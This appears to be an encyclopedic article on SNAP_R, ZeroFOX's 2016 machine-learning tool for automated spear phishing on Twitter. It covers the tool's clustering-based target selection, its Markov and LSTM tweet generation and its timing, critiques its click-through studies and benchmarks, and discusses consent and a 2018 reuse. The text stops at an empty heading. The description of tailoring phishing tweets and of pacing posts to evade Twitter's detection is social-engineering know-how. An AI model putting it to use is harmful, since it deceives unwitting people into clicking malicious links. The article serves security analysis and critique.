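# SNAP_R: ZeroFOX's 2016 experiment in automated spear phishing on Twitter

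## The 2016 talk and the problem it addressed

SNAP_R (Social Network Automated Phishing with Reconnaissance) was a program that picked out Twitter users, read their recent posts and sent each of them a link in a tweet tailored to their interests. John Seymour and Philip Tully, data scientists at the Baltimore security company ZeroFOX (later spelled ZeroFox), wrote it in about two months, according to Computerworld. They presented it in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016 at Black Hat, one of the security industry's main conferences, and on 6 August at the hacker convention DEF CON 24. They called SNAP_R the first program to automate a whole spear phishing campaign on Twitter and reported that at least 30% of the people in a small test had clicked the link.

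According to the DEF CON listing for Tully and Seymour's *Weaponizing Data Science for Social Engineering* (2016), Seymour was a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, interested in how researchers put together datasets of malware. Tully had recently moved into security from research on models of neural circuits, and was finishing a joint doctorate at the Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden and the University of Edinburgh. Their employer, ZeroFox, protected organisations from threats on social media and already used machine learning to do so. In a presentation, ZeroFox (2015) described software that looked for impostor profiles and malicious links, and put the volume at about 100 million unique links a day. The company stood to gain from worry about phishing on Twitter, which is relevant when judging its figures.

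Seymour and Tully wrote three accounts of the work, which differ in places. For the conference they produced an eight-page white paper and a 39-slide deck, both titled *Weaponizing Data Science for Social Engineering*. A longer academic paper followed in 2018. According to the white paper, they trained SNAP_R's text generator on Reddit posts, tweets and phishing messages from penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses in an organisation's defences. The slides mention only a training set of more than two million tweets. They also report a two-hour contest between the program and a person, which the white paper omits. In the 2018 paper, the researchers say that their system outperformed humans at the same task.

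### Effort and success

Social engineering means getting into a system or obtaining information by deceiving people instead of breaking software. Its most familiar form is phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages to get people to open a harmful link or give up information. Sending a fake bank notice to a million addresses costs hardly more than sending it to a thousand, so it can be worthwhile even if nearly everyone ignores it. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors each message to its recipient, for instance by mentioning a conference they just attended. These messages are more convincing, but someone has to research each recipient and write the text.

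Seymour and Tully illustrated this trade-off with a chart of effort against success rate. It shows ordinary phishing as "mostly automated" with a success rate of 5–14%, while spear phishing is "highly manual" and succeeds 45% of the time. They placed SNAP_R at little effort and a success rate above 30%. In the white paper, they described their aim as combining the "shotgun approach" of mass campaigns with the specificity of targeted ones.

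The placement of the 45% figure on the chart is misleading. Seymour and Tully took it from a study of account theft by researchers at Google and the University of California, San Diego. *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion: Manual Account Hijacking in the Wild* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014) examined traffic to 100 online forms that criminals had built with Google's tools and that Google had taken down as phishing pages. For each form, the researchers divided the number of submissions by the number of page views. The average was 13.7%, and the rates ranged from 3% to 45%. The 45% therefore comes from the most successful page in the sample. It measures how many people who had already reached the page filled in the form, which is a later and more damaging step than clicking a link. The researchers also did not choose these pages as examples of spear phishing. "Manual" in the title refers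 to criminals who work through stolen accounts by hand, and the researchers warned that the forms might not be representative of phishing pages in general.

The chart therefore has no measured success rate for tailored messages written by people. It is still plausible that tailoring helps, but the chart doesn't show how much success an attacker would give up by having SNAP_R write the messages. It also compares two different kinds of quantity, since the figure for SNAP_R is a click-through rate, the share of people sent a link who clicked it.

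The effort axis has no units, only "low" and "high", but Seymour gave reporters some numbers. MIT Technology Review's *This AI Will Craft Tweets That You'll Never Know Are Spam* (2016) reports that spear phishing "takes tens of minutes per target"; Computerworld gave five to ten minutes for a single email. Even at five minutes per email, a person sends only twelve an hour and gets five or six clicks if 45% of recipients click. A program with a click-through rate of 33%, the figure Computerworld reported for SNAP_R, gets more clicks than that person once it sends seventeen messages an hour. "It's slightly less effective but it's dramatically more efficient," Seymour said.

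Writing speed was only one limit on SNAP_R's throughput, the number of people it could contact in a given time. Computerworld reported that the program could generate thousands of tweets in seconds or minutes, depending on the hardware, but Twitter would not have let one account post them at that pace. Seymour and Tully expected Twitter to find and close any account that sent phishing links indiscriminately, and they made the program keep to Twitter's rate limits, the caps on how much an account may do in a given period. These constraints are one reason SNAP_R selected its targets instead of writing to everybody.

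### Attack tools and machine learning in 2016

By 2016, security researchers had used machine learning for years, mostly for defence. Seymour and Tully listed its usual applications as detecting intrusions, classifying malware, spotting the traffic of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and filtering spam. Attackers and penetration testers had automated tools too, such as Metasploit, but these did not learn from data. The standard program for social engineering was the Social-Engineer Toolkit, which automated the payload, the part of an attack that does the harm once the victim has been deceived. Its users still had to gather information about their targets themselves, and it did not tailor messages to each target. SNAP_R was meant to automate both tasks.

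The closest thing to a predecessor was Honey-Phish, a defensive program that Robbie Gallagher, a security engineer at the software company Atlassian, presented at the ShmooCon conference in January 2016. Gallagher (2016), in *Where Do the Phishers Live?*, tried to locate the people behind scam emails by phishing them in return. Honey-Phish automatically answered each scam email with a message containing a unique link. If the scammer clicked it, a web page recorded their browser details and IP address, which Gallagher could use to estimate their location.

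Honey-Phish wrote its replies with a Markov model, a text generator that picks each word based on how often words followed one another in its training text. Hackaday (2016) reported from the talk that Gallagher first trained it on the script of *The Big Lebowski*, which was not in the first person, and then on old books from Project Gutenberg, whose English was too archaic. Posts from Reddit's personal finance forum worked better because people there write in the first person about debts and money troubles, which scammers hope to hear about.

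In 41 email exchanges, two scammers clicked the link, a rate of 4.9%. Seymour and Tully described this as two phishers who "responded" to 41 emails, although Hackaday counted clicks, not replies. Seymour and Tully blamed the low number on the model's English, which was noticeably different from a person's. The samples in Gallagher's written version of *Where Do the Phishers Live?* do include some incoherent replies. That version also gives a later count of 14 clicks in about 355 exchanges, or just under 4% (Gallagher gives 3.38%).

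These numbers are weak evidence that bad grammar was the problem. There were only two clicks, and the 4.9% rate is almost exactly the bottom of the range that Seymour and Tully quoted for ordinary phishing. The recipients were also professional deceivers, who may have had other reasons to avoid a stranger's link. Still, the diagnosis shaped SNAP_R. Seymour and Tully kept the Markov model as one of its two ways of writing, added a neural network as the other, and moved from email to Twitter, where odd English would attract less notice.

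SNAP_R was one of several offensive uses of machine learning presented in Las Vegas that week. ZeroFox's *Black Hat Recap 2016* (2016) describes a talk whose speakers used Markov chains to disguise data from defensive software. It also highlights a phishing study in which Facebook messages drew more clicks than similar emails when they addressed people by first name, and fewer when they did not. Seymour and Tully wanted a program to find such personal details and write the messages.

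### Why Twitter

Clumsy sentences, a warning sign in an email, were normal on Twitter in 2016. Tweets were limited to 140 characters, and people abbreviated, dropped words and used emojis to fit. Seymour and Tully called the resulting dialect "Twitterese" and thought it suited a text generator because readers forgave broken English and a short text offered fewer chances to make a mistake. Tully told MIT Technology Review that people on Twitter also expected to hear from strangers. Some recipients of SNAP_R's test tweets replied that the link was broken and asked for it again.

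The character limit also helped because it led users to routinely pass their links through shortening services, which replace a long web address with a brief one. Nobody could see where a shortened link led before clicking, and a link that might have looked suspicious in an email looked normal on Twitter. Seymour and Tully showed in their slides that Google's shortener, goo.gl, accepted a malicious address they had deliberately chosen.

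Twitter users also published their interests, job titles and daily habits, which brought them attention. Twitter's open programming interface let software read and publish posts, so a program could download a stranger's recent tweets, work out a topic and post a message about it without anyone opening a browser. The tool depended on public posts, and Seymour and Tully noted that users could defeat it completely by setting their accounts to "protected", so that only approved followers could read them.

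Little of this was specific to Twitter. The two researchers wrote in their slides that their methods would also work on other social networks and, with new training data, in other languages. Tully told The Cipher Brief that the vulnerability lay in Twitter's users and not in the network itself, because people can be unsure on any digital medium whether a bot or a human is writing. In the same interview, Evan Blair, ZeroFOX's chief business officer, said that companies watched their internal networks closely but could see almost nothing of what reached their employees through social media.

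### The release of the code

ZeroFOX released a version of SNAP_R publicly. The Register's *Hackers unleash smart Twitter phishing tool that snags two in three users* (2016) mentioned a zip archive that anyone could download, and the company still lists the program among its public code on GitHub as a "pen-testing tool" based on machine learning. Computerworld reported that Seymour and Tully had built a defect into the released version to hinder malicious use, and that they offered to remove it for security researchers whose identity they had verified. The report does not describe the defect. It would probably have stopped casual users, but a capable programmer could have looked for it in the source code and repaired it.

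In the white paper, the researchers restricted the code to "educational research purposes" and suggested that organisations might use it for internal penetration testing, recruiting staff or engaging with people on social media. They and their colleagues talked most about testing, in which a company could send harmless SNAP_R tweets to its own employees and see who clicked. Blair told Computerworld that many Twitter users had never considered that a tweet could be a phishing message. Blair also told The Cipher Brief that a defensive company has reason to do offensive research because the attacks produce data for training its own detection systems.

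Publishing a working attack tool needs justification, because criminals can download it too. Seymour and Tully argued that criminals would soon have the capability anyway, since machine learning was "rapidly becoming automated". Their own project supports this claim somewhat, since two people built the program in two months. But both were doctoral students who specialised in data science, and Mike Murray, head of security research at the mobile security company Lookout, told MIT Technology Review that the need for such expertise would delay real attacks. Murray called the prospect "scary", but noted that Google, a leader in the field, had an email app that could suggest only one-sentence replies. Tully did not expect widespread criminal use right away either, but he thought that the tools were getting easier to use and that one passable sentence was enough on social media.

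Murray and Tully disagree less than they seem to, because Murray was thinking of email and Tully of tweets. But Murray's objection weakens ZeroFOX's case for releasing the program. If a shortage of expertise held attackers back in 2016, a public copy removed part of that obstacle. The argument that attackers would have developed the capability anyway is then weaker for the years before they had done so.

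## How SNAP_R chose its targets and wrote its tweets

SNAP_R processed a list of Twitter usernames in three stages. It selected targets, chose a topic and a posting time for each, and generated the text. For example, the list might include a sales director at a software company who joined Twitter seven years ago, has several thousand followers, and tweets mostly about cycling, usually late in the evening.

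### Target selection

At this stage the program used only profile data. In their slides, Seymour and Tully list the number of followers and accounts followed, the account's age, the text of the user's description, and whether the user had changed Twitter's default settings. In the white paper, they add job titles and membership of particular Twitter lists.

SNAP_R grouped users with similar profiles using k-means clustering, a standard method. K-means treats each profile as a point whose coordinates are the profile's numbers, so similar profiles lie close together. The algorithm places a chosen number of centres among the points and assigns each point to its nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. Seymour and Tully (2018) used three groups in *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on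 Social Media*. They had also tried four other clustering methods, and reported a silhouette score of 0.71 for the version they chose.

The silhouette score measures how cleanly the groups separate. For each point, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its own group, and *b* its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The point's score is then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

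The score runs from −1 to 1. It is close to 1 for a point much nearer to its own group than to any other, about 0 for a point on the border, and negative for a point that probably belongs in another group. If the sales director's average distance is 2.9 to their own group and 10 to the nearest other group, their score is (10 − 2.9) / 10, or 0.71. A clustering's score is the average over all its points. Seymour and Tully counted 0.5 to 0.7 as "reasonable" structure, and *Silhouettes*, a note from the University of Massachusetts Boston, counts anything above 0.7 as strong.

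The profiles fell into three fairly distinct groups, but the score does not measure clicking. Two groups could differ sharply in followers and account age and still click at the same rate. Seymour and Tully wrote that they had "empirically identified" one group as likely to produce successful phishing, but they did not give click-through rates for the three groups or say how many profiles they had sorted.

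Users in the group they kept had old accounts with many followers, many posts, and many changed default settings. Their descriptions included company names and job titles such as "CEO". The sales director fits this group. The example of a high-value user in the slides is Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Some of these traits show how valuable a person would be to an attacker, and others show how likely the person is to see a tweet. Seymour told Computerworld that the owner of an inactive account would probably never see the message. Neither kind of trait shows that someone is easy to deceive, and a person with a large following and years on Twitter may have seen more spam than a newcomer. Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA Researchers Present Deep Sea Phishing Exercise* quotes Tully as saying that SNAP_R was "designed to only target people who are likely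 to click on links". To show that the program picked people who were more likely to click, the researchers would have had to send the same tweets to users it had rejected, but they published no such comparison.

### Topic and time

Once SNAP_R had selected the sales director, it downloaded their recent tweets. The operator could set how many requests SNAP_R made to Twitter for each person. More requests gave it more tweets to work from but left time for fewer people.

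To find a topic, the program counted how often each word appeared, excluding stopwords (common words such as "the" and "with" that carry little meaning). The most frequent word became the seed, the topic word from which the text generator started. For the sales director it might be "bike". Seymour and Tully tried several ways of extracting a topic and found this count as effective as the more complex ones, though they did not describe the alternatives or how they compared them.

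According to the white paper's abstract, which The Register quoted, SNAP_R also drew topics from the accounts that the target followed or retweeted. But when Seymour and Tully describe the method, they mention only the target's own timeline, and the 2018 abstract no longer mentions anyone else's posts.

SNAP_R chose when to tweet in a similar way. It sorted the user's past tweets by the hour of posting, took the busiest hour, and scheduled its own tweet for a random minute within it. In Seymour and Tully's example, the busiest hour is 22, so the tweet goes out between 10 and 11 p.m. The researchers said that scheduling had a large effect on clicks.

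The researchers also considered using the user's feelings about a topic, locations attached to photos, patterns of behaviour, and events the user had attended or planned to attend. A human spear phisher would look for this kind of detail, but the white paper lists them only as ideas.

### The Markov model

SNAP_R built its Markov model from the target's own recent tweets. In such a model, the next word depends only on the current one. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains how to estimate the probability that word B follows word A by dividing the number of times B follows A by the number of times A occurs.

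Suppose the sales director has posted only three tweets: "my bike is fast", "my bike is dirty" and "my coffee is cold". The word "my" occurs three times, followed twice by "bike" and once by "coffee". Counting all the pairs gives these transition probabilities:

| Current word | Next word and its probability |
|---|---|
| my | bike 2/3, coffee 1/3 |
| bike | is 1 |
| coffee | is 1 |
| is | fast 1/3, dirty 1/3, cold 1/3 |

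To write a sentence, the program starts with a word and repeatedly draws the next one at random according to these probabilities. Starting from "my", the chance of producing "my coffee is dirty" is 1/3 × 1 × 1/3, or 1/9. The sales director never wrote that sentence, but it is passable English. "My coffee is fast" is equally likely, because the word after "is" depends only on "is", not on "coffee". For this reason, the output of Markov models often drifts into nonsense.

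The example also shows why the model did badly with users who had posted little. It can produce six sentences, three of which are the original tweets, with probabilities of 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9. The model therefore copies an existing tweet more than half the time. This is called overfitting, when a model reproduces its training data instead of capturing patterns that hold more widely. Seymour and Tully observed it in their tests for users with few posts.

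Choosing each word based on more of the preceding words makes the model's sentences more coherent, but it also leads to more copying. Jurafsky and Martin built a model that used the three preceding words to choose the next. They built it from Shakespeare's works, which at about 885,000 words are far longer than a Twitter timeline. Even so, the model had only seven possible continuations after "It cannot be", counting the full stop, and one of the sentences it generated contained a phrase copied from *King John*.

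Because the model was built from past tweets, the tweets it wrote could also be about subjects that were no longer current. Computerworld gave the example of the Rio Olympics, which was a good topic in July 2016 but would be a poor one by December. But the model took only seconds to train and worked in any language the target used.

### The neural network

SNAP_R's neural network was an LSTM, short for long short-term memory network. It belongs to the family of recurrent neural networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and carry information forward as they go. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, give the basic calculation for the simplest such network:

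hₜ = g(U hₜ₋₁ + W xₜ)

Here xₜ is a list of numbers that represents the current word, and hₜ₋₁ is the network's hidden state, another list of numbers, computed at the previous word. Training sets the weights U and W, and g is a fixed non-linear function. The new state hₜ combines the current word with information from the earlier words, and the network uses it to give every possible next word a probability. After "my coffee is", the state can still hold information about "coffee", so the network can rate "cold" as more likely than "fast". An LSTM adds gates that control how much old information to keep at each step, which helps the network connect words that are far apart.

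During training, the network predicts each next word in a large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. SNAP_R's network had three layers of about 500 units each. Seymour and Tully trained it on more than two million tweets for 5.5 days, using a rented Amazon machine that cost 65 cents an hour, or about $86 in total. That figure covers one training run and leaves out failed attempts and two months of the researchers' time. Even so, a criminal in 2016 could clearly have afforded the computing power.

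Seymour and Tully trained the network only once, rather than retraining it for each target. For the sales director, the program started the network from the word "bike". This made the LSTM less personal than the Markov model, which took all its words from the target's own tweets. The LSTM took only its seed from the target and built its sentences from the language of millions of strangers. In the slides, the researchers rated the LSTM's accuracy as "high" and the Markov model's as "medium", but did not say what they had measured.

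Seymour and Tully wrote in the white paper that their method worked across languages "out-of-the-box", but only the Markov model did, because the LSTM needed retraining for each new language.

### What the network learned from

The white paper and the slides describe the training data differently, and the 2018 paper gives a third version. In it, Seymour and Tully say they pre-trained the model "using the Twitter GloVe embeddings". These are lists of numbers that represent words, computed from how often words appear together. Stanford NLP, which distributes the embeddings on its *GloVe* web page, gives their source as two billion tweets.

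The slides and the 2018 paper may describe different parts of the same process. GloVe vectors give a network a starting point by representing words with similar meanings as similar numbers, but the network still needs running text to learn how words follow one another. The two million tweets could have supplied that text. No standard collection existed of the phishing messages that the white paper mentions, so Seymour and Tully assembled their own from various sources, including a phishing post on Facebook. They did not say how many messages they found.

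The number of phishing messages in the training text matters for explaining why people clicked. The researchers wrote in the white paper that SNAP_R learned the statistical patterns of successful spear phishing campaigns. If phishing messages made up a large part of the training text, the network could have picked up phrases that persuade people to click. If there were only a handful among two million tweets, it mostly learned to imitate ordinary tweets, and the clicks must have come largely from the topic, the timing and people's general willingness to open links.

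### The finished tweet

The tweet that reached the sales director consisted of their username, the generated text and a link shortened by Google's goo.gl service. Because it began with the username, Twitter treated it as a reply and showed it to few other people, so somebody else was less likely to click the link and distort the count. The program could also send a question taken from a social engineering contest at DEF CON to test whether people would give away information. The researchers named answers to these questions as a second measure of success but reported no results for them.

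MIT Technology Review printed two of the machine-written tweets. One began "I've been very happy with my Microsoft Surface, nice to see you there" and ended with a note that there was still time to sign up. The phrases are fluent but don't belong together. The first is about a tablet computer, the next seems to refer to a meeting, and the last advertises an unnamed event. The other tweet reads like a customer's complaint about a modem and gives no reason to open the link. Both depend on a reader who is used to fragments and curious enough to click.

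The tailoring was shallow. When SNAP_R used the LSTM, it adapted the tweet to its recipient through only one frequent word and one hour of the day. If a student also tweeted mostly about bikes at ten in the evening, the program would from then on have treated the student just like the sales director. Seymour told Computerworld that a person's career could suggest a subject that might entice them, but in the papers SNAP_R uses job titles only to select targets. Counting words also doesn't distinguish praise from complaint, so someone who tweeted furiously about an airline for a week would have received a tweet about that airline, possibly a cheerful one.

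SNAP_R's tweets were much less personal than a message that mentions a colleague by name or a conference the recipient just attended. The program did automate research on individuals, as Seymour and Tully claimed, but that research consisted of two counts. According to their slides, the researchers themselves added a believable profile for the sending account and some ordinary posts.

### Limits and countermeasures

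Seymour and Tully called Twitter's rate limits the system's largest bottleneck. In the slides, they had described SNAP_R as "arbitrarily scalable with the number of machines", but extra machines would not by themselves have raised those limits.

A protected account was the surest defence, but SNAP_R's preferred targets were the people least likely to use one. An executive with thousands of followers and a company name in their profile usually uses Twitter to reach strangers, who can't read a protected account's tweets.

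The other measures Seymour and Tully named relied on somebody noticing the attack. They advised people not to click on links from strangers, which went against the habits that had attracted them to Twitter. They asked whether link-shortening services should be responsible for malware. They said bots "can be detected", without explaining how, and urged people to report spam because Twitter was good at flagging the accounts that sent it. Few other people saw each tweet, so a report generally had to come from a recipient who had recognised it as spam. Closing the sending account would stop its campaign however well the program wrote, and Twitter later restricted an account that ran SNAP_R.

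## What the click-through tests measured

Seymour and Tully tried SNAP_R on strangers twice in 2016. In a pilot, the program tweeted links to 90 people. In a two-hour contest, it competed with a journalist to get more clicks.

### The pilot

The 90 recipients had all used the hashtag #cat. After two hours, 17% of them, or about 15 people, had clicked. After two days, Seymour and Tully put the click-through rate at between 30% and 66%.

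The range is so wide because Seymour and Tully could not always tell people from bots. Search engines, security scanners and other bots follow links on Twitter, and click-counting services include their visits. The researchers noted in their slides that bots might account for the visits of unknown origin.

The researchers identified some human visitors by the referrer, the address of the previous page, which browsers normally pass on. Twitter routes every link through its own service, t.co, so a visitor who arrived from t.co had probably clicked the link in the tweet. Twenty-seven visits came this way, which is 30% of 90. The researchers counted a further 36%, about 32 visits, as human because of their location, bringing the total to 66%. Their slides mention "unique locations", presumably because a bot that checks many links would visit them all from the same place.

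The lower figure is safer, and Seymour and Tully used it in their chart of effort and success. It could still be too low, because people can arrive without a referrer. Bursztein and colleagues found no referrer on more than 99% of visits to the phishing forms they studied, probably because most victims came from emails, which don't pass one on. Clicks in Twitter's phone app might also have lacked a referrer. The upper figure depends on location, which is weak evidence because bots can run from anywhere. In the white paper, Seymour and Tully called the whole range a "success rate" and did not mention bots.

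A click rate from only 90 people is also imprecise. If 27 of 90 click, the true rate among similar users could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 40% (a 95% confidence interval). The people tested had tweeted about cats, whereas the researchers had designed SNAP_R to single out executives and other valuable targets.

### The contest

Gizmodo's *Hackers Have Already Started to Weaponize Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that SNAP_R competed against Thomas Fox-Brewster, a staff writer at Forbes. In two hours, the program tweeted at 819 people and got 275 clicks, while Fox-Brewster got 49. This was probably the test MIT Technology Review described, in which about a third of the people targeted through the hashtag #Pokemon clicked.

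Seymour and Tully have given two figures for the number of people Fox-Brewster contacted. In the slides it is about 200, and in their 2018 paper it is 129. The choice changes his click-through rate considerably:

| | SNAP_R | Journalist (slides) | Journalist (2018 paper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 819 | about 200 | 129 |
| People contacted per minute | 6.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Clicks | 275 | 49 | 49 |
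| Click-through rate | 33.6% | 24.5% | 38.0% |

SNAP_R got 5.6 times as many clicks as the journalist in both sets of figures. In the slides' figures, it contacted 4.1 times as many people and its click-through rate was 1.37 times as high (4.1 × 1.37 ≈ 5.6). In the later figures, its click-through rate was only 0.88 times the journalist's, so its lead came entirely from contacting more people, 6.35 times as many.

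The differences in click-through rate could also be luck. The usual check compares the gap between two rates with its standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce:

SE = √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people each side contacted, and p is the share of all those people who clicked. If Fox-Brewster contacted 129 people, p is 324/948, or 34.2%, the standard error is 4.5 percentage points, and the gap is 4.4 points in the journalist's favour. If the two sides were equally persuasive, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. If Fox-Brewster contacted 200 people, the standard error is 3.7 points and the gap is 9.1 points in SNAP_R's favour. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about once in 75 contests. The slides therefore support the claim that SNAP_R's messages worked better than the journalist's,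 but the later count does not.

The later count of 129 is probably right, because it is exact and Gizmodo also reported it, whereas Seymour and Tully marked the 200 as approximate. By that count, their claim to have outperformed humans holds for total clicks but not for click-through rate.

### What the two sides were doing

Fox-Brewster's task also differed somewhat from SNAP_R's. Seymour and Tully noted in their slides that he was "Copy/Pasting messages to different hashtags". He averaged one message every 56 seconds if he reached 129 people in the two hours, or one every 36 seconds if he reached 200. Nobody can research a stranger and write to them that quickly, and Seymour had told Computerworld that one spear phishing email takes five to ten minutes. Fox-Brewster was in effect doing ordinary phishing by hand, so the contest did not compare SNAP_R with human spear phishing. A practised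 phisher might also have done better than a journalist.

A simple script without machine learning could also have posted the journalist's prepared messages at SNAP_R's speed. With 819 messages, it would have drawn 311 clicks at a click-through rate of 38.0%, more than SNAP_R's 275, or 201 clicks at a rate of 24.5%. Seymour and Tully did not run such a script, so the contest cannot show whether tailoring the tweets was worth the effort.

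The pilot had the same gap, because no control group received a tweet on a topic unrelated to their interests. Phishing researchers had used control groups before. *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments* (Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz, 2006) describes a study by Jagatic and colleagues, who sent people emails that seemed to come from a close friend. Over 70% of the recipients entered their login details on the linked page, compared with 15% of a control group whose email came from an invented stranger at the same internet domain. The difference shows how much the friend's name contributed. For SNAP_R, nobody knows how many people would have clicked a link in any short, friendly tweet.

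The two sides of the contest may also have written to different kinds of people, since Fox-Brewster moved between hashtags. SNAP_R's makers believed that timing had a large effect on clicks, but the contest lasted only two hours, so the tool could not wait for each user's busiest hour.

In the 2018 paper, Seymour and Tully label the contest's clicks "maximum", so some of them may have come from bots. In the pilot, fewer than half of the visits they were willing to count as human had come from t.co. If the same proportion held in the contest, about 126 of SNAP_R's 275 clicks came from t.co, a click-through rate of 15%. The pilot's rate after two hours was 17%, about half SNAP_R's rate in the contest. Bots could explain the difference, but so could a later count or a more receptive audience. Bots would have visited the journalist's links too, so they cast more doubt on the individual rates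 than on the comparison between SNAP_R and the journalist.

Even a genuine click did not mean an attack would have succeeded. The link was harmless, and in the white paper Seymour and Tully used a click "to simulate a successful pwn", hacker slang for taking over a machine or account. A real attacker would also have needed a flaw in the visitor's software, or a page where the visitor would type a password.

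### The benchmarks

Seymour and Tully compared their results with success rates of 5–14% for mass phishing and 45% for spear phishing. The 45% is the share of visitors who filled in the form on the most successful of 100 phishing pages, not the share of people who clicked a link. The average across the 100 pages was 13.78%.

Bursztein and colleagues divided account theft into automated, manual and targeted classes. They put highly targeted phishing campaigns in the targeted class and studied only the manual one, in which thieves take any account that looks lucrative. In the sample of pages they examined, those with low rates were crude forms that asked only for a username and password, so page quality probably explains part of the range from 3% to 45%. The victims were unusual too, since more than 99% of the stolen email addresses ended in .edu, the domain of American universities.

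Others besides Seymour and Tully had trouble with this study. Within about a week of its presentation, Warner (2014) had found at least 110 news articles about it and complained in *Phishing Success Rates and Google Phish* that the press had "wildly misinterpreted" the findings.

The form rates could be more useful for estimating what happens after a click. If 30% of recipients open a link and 13.78% of those visitors fill in the form, about 4% of recipients give up their details. This is a rough illustration, because people who click links in tweets may behave differently from those who click links in emails.

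The white paper cites two works from 2006 for the 5–14% range, an article in the *Journal of Accountancy* and the study by Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz. It describes these rates as coming from "large-scale phishing campaigns", but Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz ran a university experiment. They used a popular auction site whose users could send each other questions, and forwarded altered versions of these questions in emails that appeared to come from the site. The links were genuine but disguised to look suspicious. Wary users would reject them, so accepting one indicated that a user would have fallen for a real attack. This let the researchers estimate an attack's success rate, without seeing anyone's password, at 11%.

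Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz's study is an odd benchmark for untailored phishing because they were testing "context-aware" attacks, which use information about the victim. In their experiment, people were no more likely to respond when the email included their username, even though the site told its users to treat the name as a sign that a message was genuine.

In the 2018 paper, Seymour and Tully drop the comparison with 45% and say instead that they tripled the success rates of historic email campaigns. The 33.6% rate is about three times 11%, but this compares tweets in 2016 with emails from a decade earlier, which went to different audiences and counted success differently.

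### Consent

MIT Technology Review called the people who received SNAP_R's tweets "unwitting subjects". People who know about a phishing test become more suspicious than usual, which gives researchers a reason to keep them unaware. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz argued that participants should not know they are taking part until the study is over. But they also held that an experiment must expose nobody to risk, and that participants or their representatives must be able to verify this. Indiana University's Human Subjects Committee authorised their study.

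Seymour and Tully don't mention any such review, or any message explaining the experiment to recipients afterwards, in the slides or the white paper. Some recipients wrote back to say that the link was broken, so the link evidently did not lead to an explanation. The harm was probably slight, since the link was safe and most people lost only a few seconds. But an outside reviewer might have asked who was checking the text before a program sent it to hundreds of strangers, a problem that came up when somebody else used SNAP_R two years later.

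### Bossetta's experiment in 2018

In the weeks before the American midterm elections of November 2018, Bossetta, a political scientist at the University of Copenhagen, used SNAP_R to send politically active Twitter users a link from a fake news outlet and see how easily they would click on it (*A Simulated Cyberattack on Twitter*, 2018). The link led to a short survey, where he told visitors that a Twitter bot had selected them for a university study. He cited Seymour and Tully as a precedent for testing users without prior consent, but obtained ethics approval from his university.

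Bossetta created an account called @DCNewsReport and paid a designer five dollars for graphics resembling the Washington Post's. He used only SNAP_R's Markov model, and added a hand emoji pointing down at the link. Google had discontinued its goo.gl service, so he switched to another Google product that let him choose how the link would look on Twitter. Every recipient saw the same "breaking news" picture and a line about a scandal involving a "rising star".

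He also replaced SNAP_R's target selection with his own. He searched for people who had tweeted about the midterms and kept those with between 50 and 400 followers, which excluded the prominent users SNAP_R preferred. From these he chose people who had used the slogans "MAGA" or "BlueWave", then read ten tweets by each to confirm that they were consistently partisan. He began sending at 3 p.m. Eastern time every day instead of finding each person's busiest hour.

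In the first round, 39 people received a tweet and nine clicked (23%). A fortieth had a protected account, which SNAP_R could not reach. The second round was to cover 196 people over four days, but Twitter stopped the account from posting automatically on the third day. By then 98 people had received a tweet, and 18 of them had clicked (18%). Bossetta gives the total as 27 clicks from 138 people, or 20%, though the two rounds add up to 137 people, which also gives 20%. He found no statistically significant difference in click rates between left-wing and right-wing users, or between people on computers and on phones.

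Bossetta's result is useful support for the pilot because he is a researcher with no security product to sell. A substantial share of strangers again clicked SNAP_R's links, this time when foreign interference on social media was constantly in the news. The rate was lower than the pilot's 30%, but with samples this small the difference could be due to chance. Bossetta took his counts from Twitter's own statistics on each tweet, so he did not need to sort visits by location.

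Bossetta's experiment did not repeat the contest, since no person competed with the program. It also did not test SNAP_R's neural network, clustering or personal scheduling. It had no control group, so the shared headline may have attracted more clicks than the personal text above it. Only seven recipients opened the sender's profile, where they could have seen that the account had a single follower. Eight of the 27 people who clicked filled in the survey, and all eight said they checked Twitter several times a day.

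One right-wing user replied with profanity and a racial slur after SNAP_R recombined the user's old posts so that an insult meant for someone else appeared to describe President Trump. Bossetta had kept the headline politically neutral but could not do the same for sentences that a Markov model assembled from partisans' tweets.

To avoid detection, Bossetta had the program wait between one and sixteen minutes after each tweet and post harmless messages in between. In the second round he reached 49 people a day, as many as SNAP_R had contacted in about seven minutes in its 2016 contest with Fox-Brewster. Even at that slower pace, Twitter restricted the account after six days of sending.

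## Its use as a warning, and what later tests found

Seymour and Tully told MIT Technology Review that machine learning could let criminals raise their success rates dramatically. However, Tully and Mike Murray of Lookout did not expect an immediate wave of attacks, and neither said when one might come.

Some of the press was less careful. Seymour and Tully had given a range of 30% to 66% for the pilot. The Register's headline said the tool "snags two in three users", though the article below it gave the range as 30 to 60 percent. Engadget's *Researcher-created Twitter bot phishes two out of three users* (2016) left out the lower figure. McGill University's *The New Spam* (2016), a short notice that referred readers to an MIT Technology Review article, credited SNAP_R with a rate of 40%, which the article had given for spear phishing messages written by hand. Infosecurity Magazine was closer,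 with 30% to 35%, and noted that manual spear phishing did better.

In September 2017, Gizmodo reported that SNAP_R had beaten its "human competitors" with a "substantially better conversion rate". There was only one human competitor, a journalist, whose conversion rate was higher than SNAP_R's according to the figures in the same article.

Gizmodo also asked security specialists whether criminals were already using AI, and they disagreed. Brian Wallace of the security company Cylance said that hackers had done so "for quite some time". Staffan Truvé of the cyber threat intelligence company Recorded Future thought that they mostly had not, because simpler automation still worked and they had no reason to pay for anything new. Murray had instead expected a shortage of skill to delay attacks.

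### The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI

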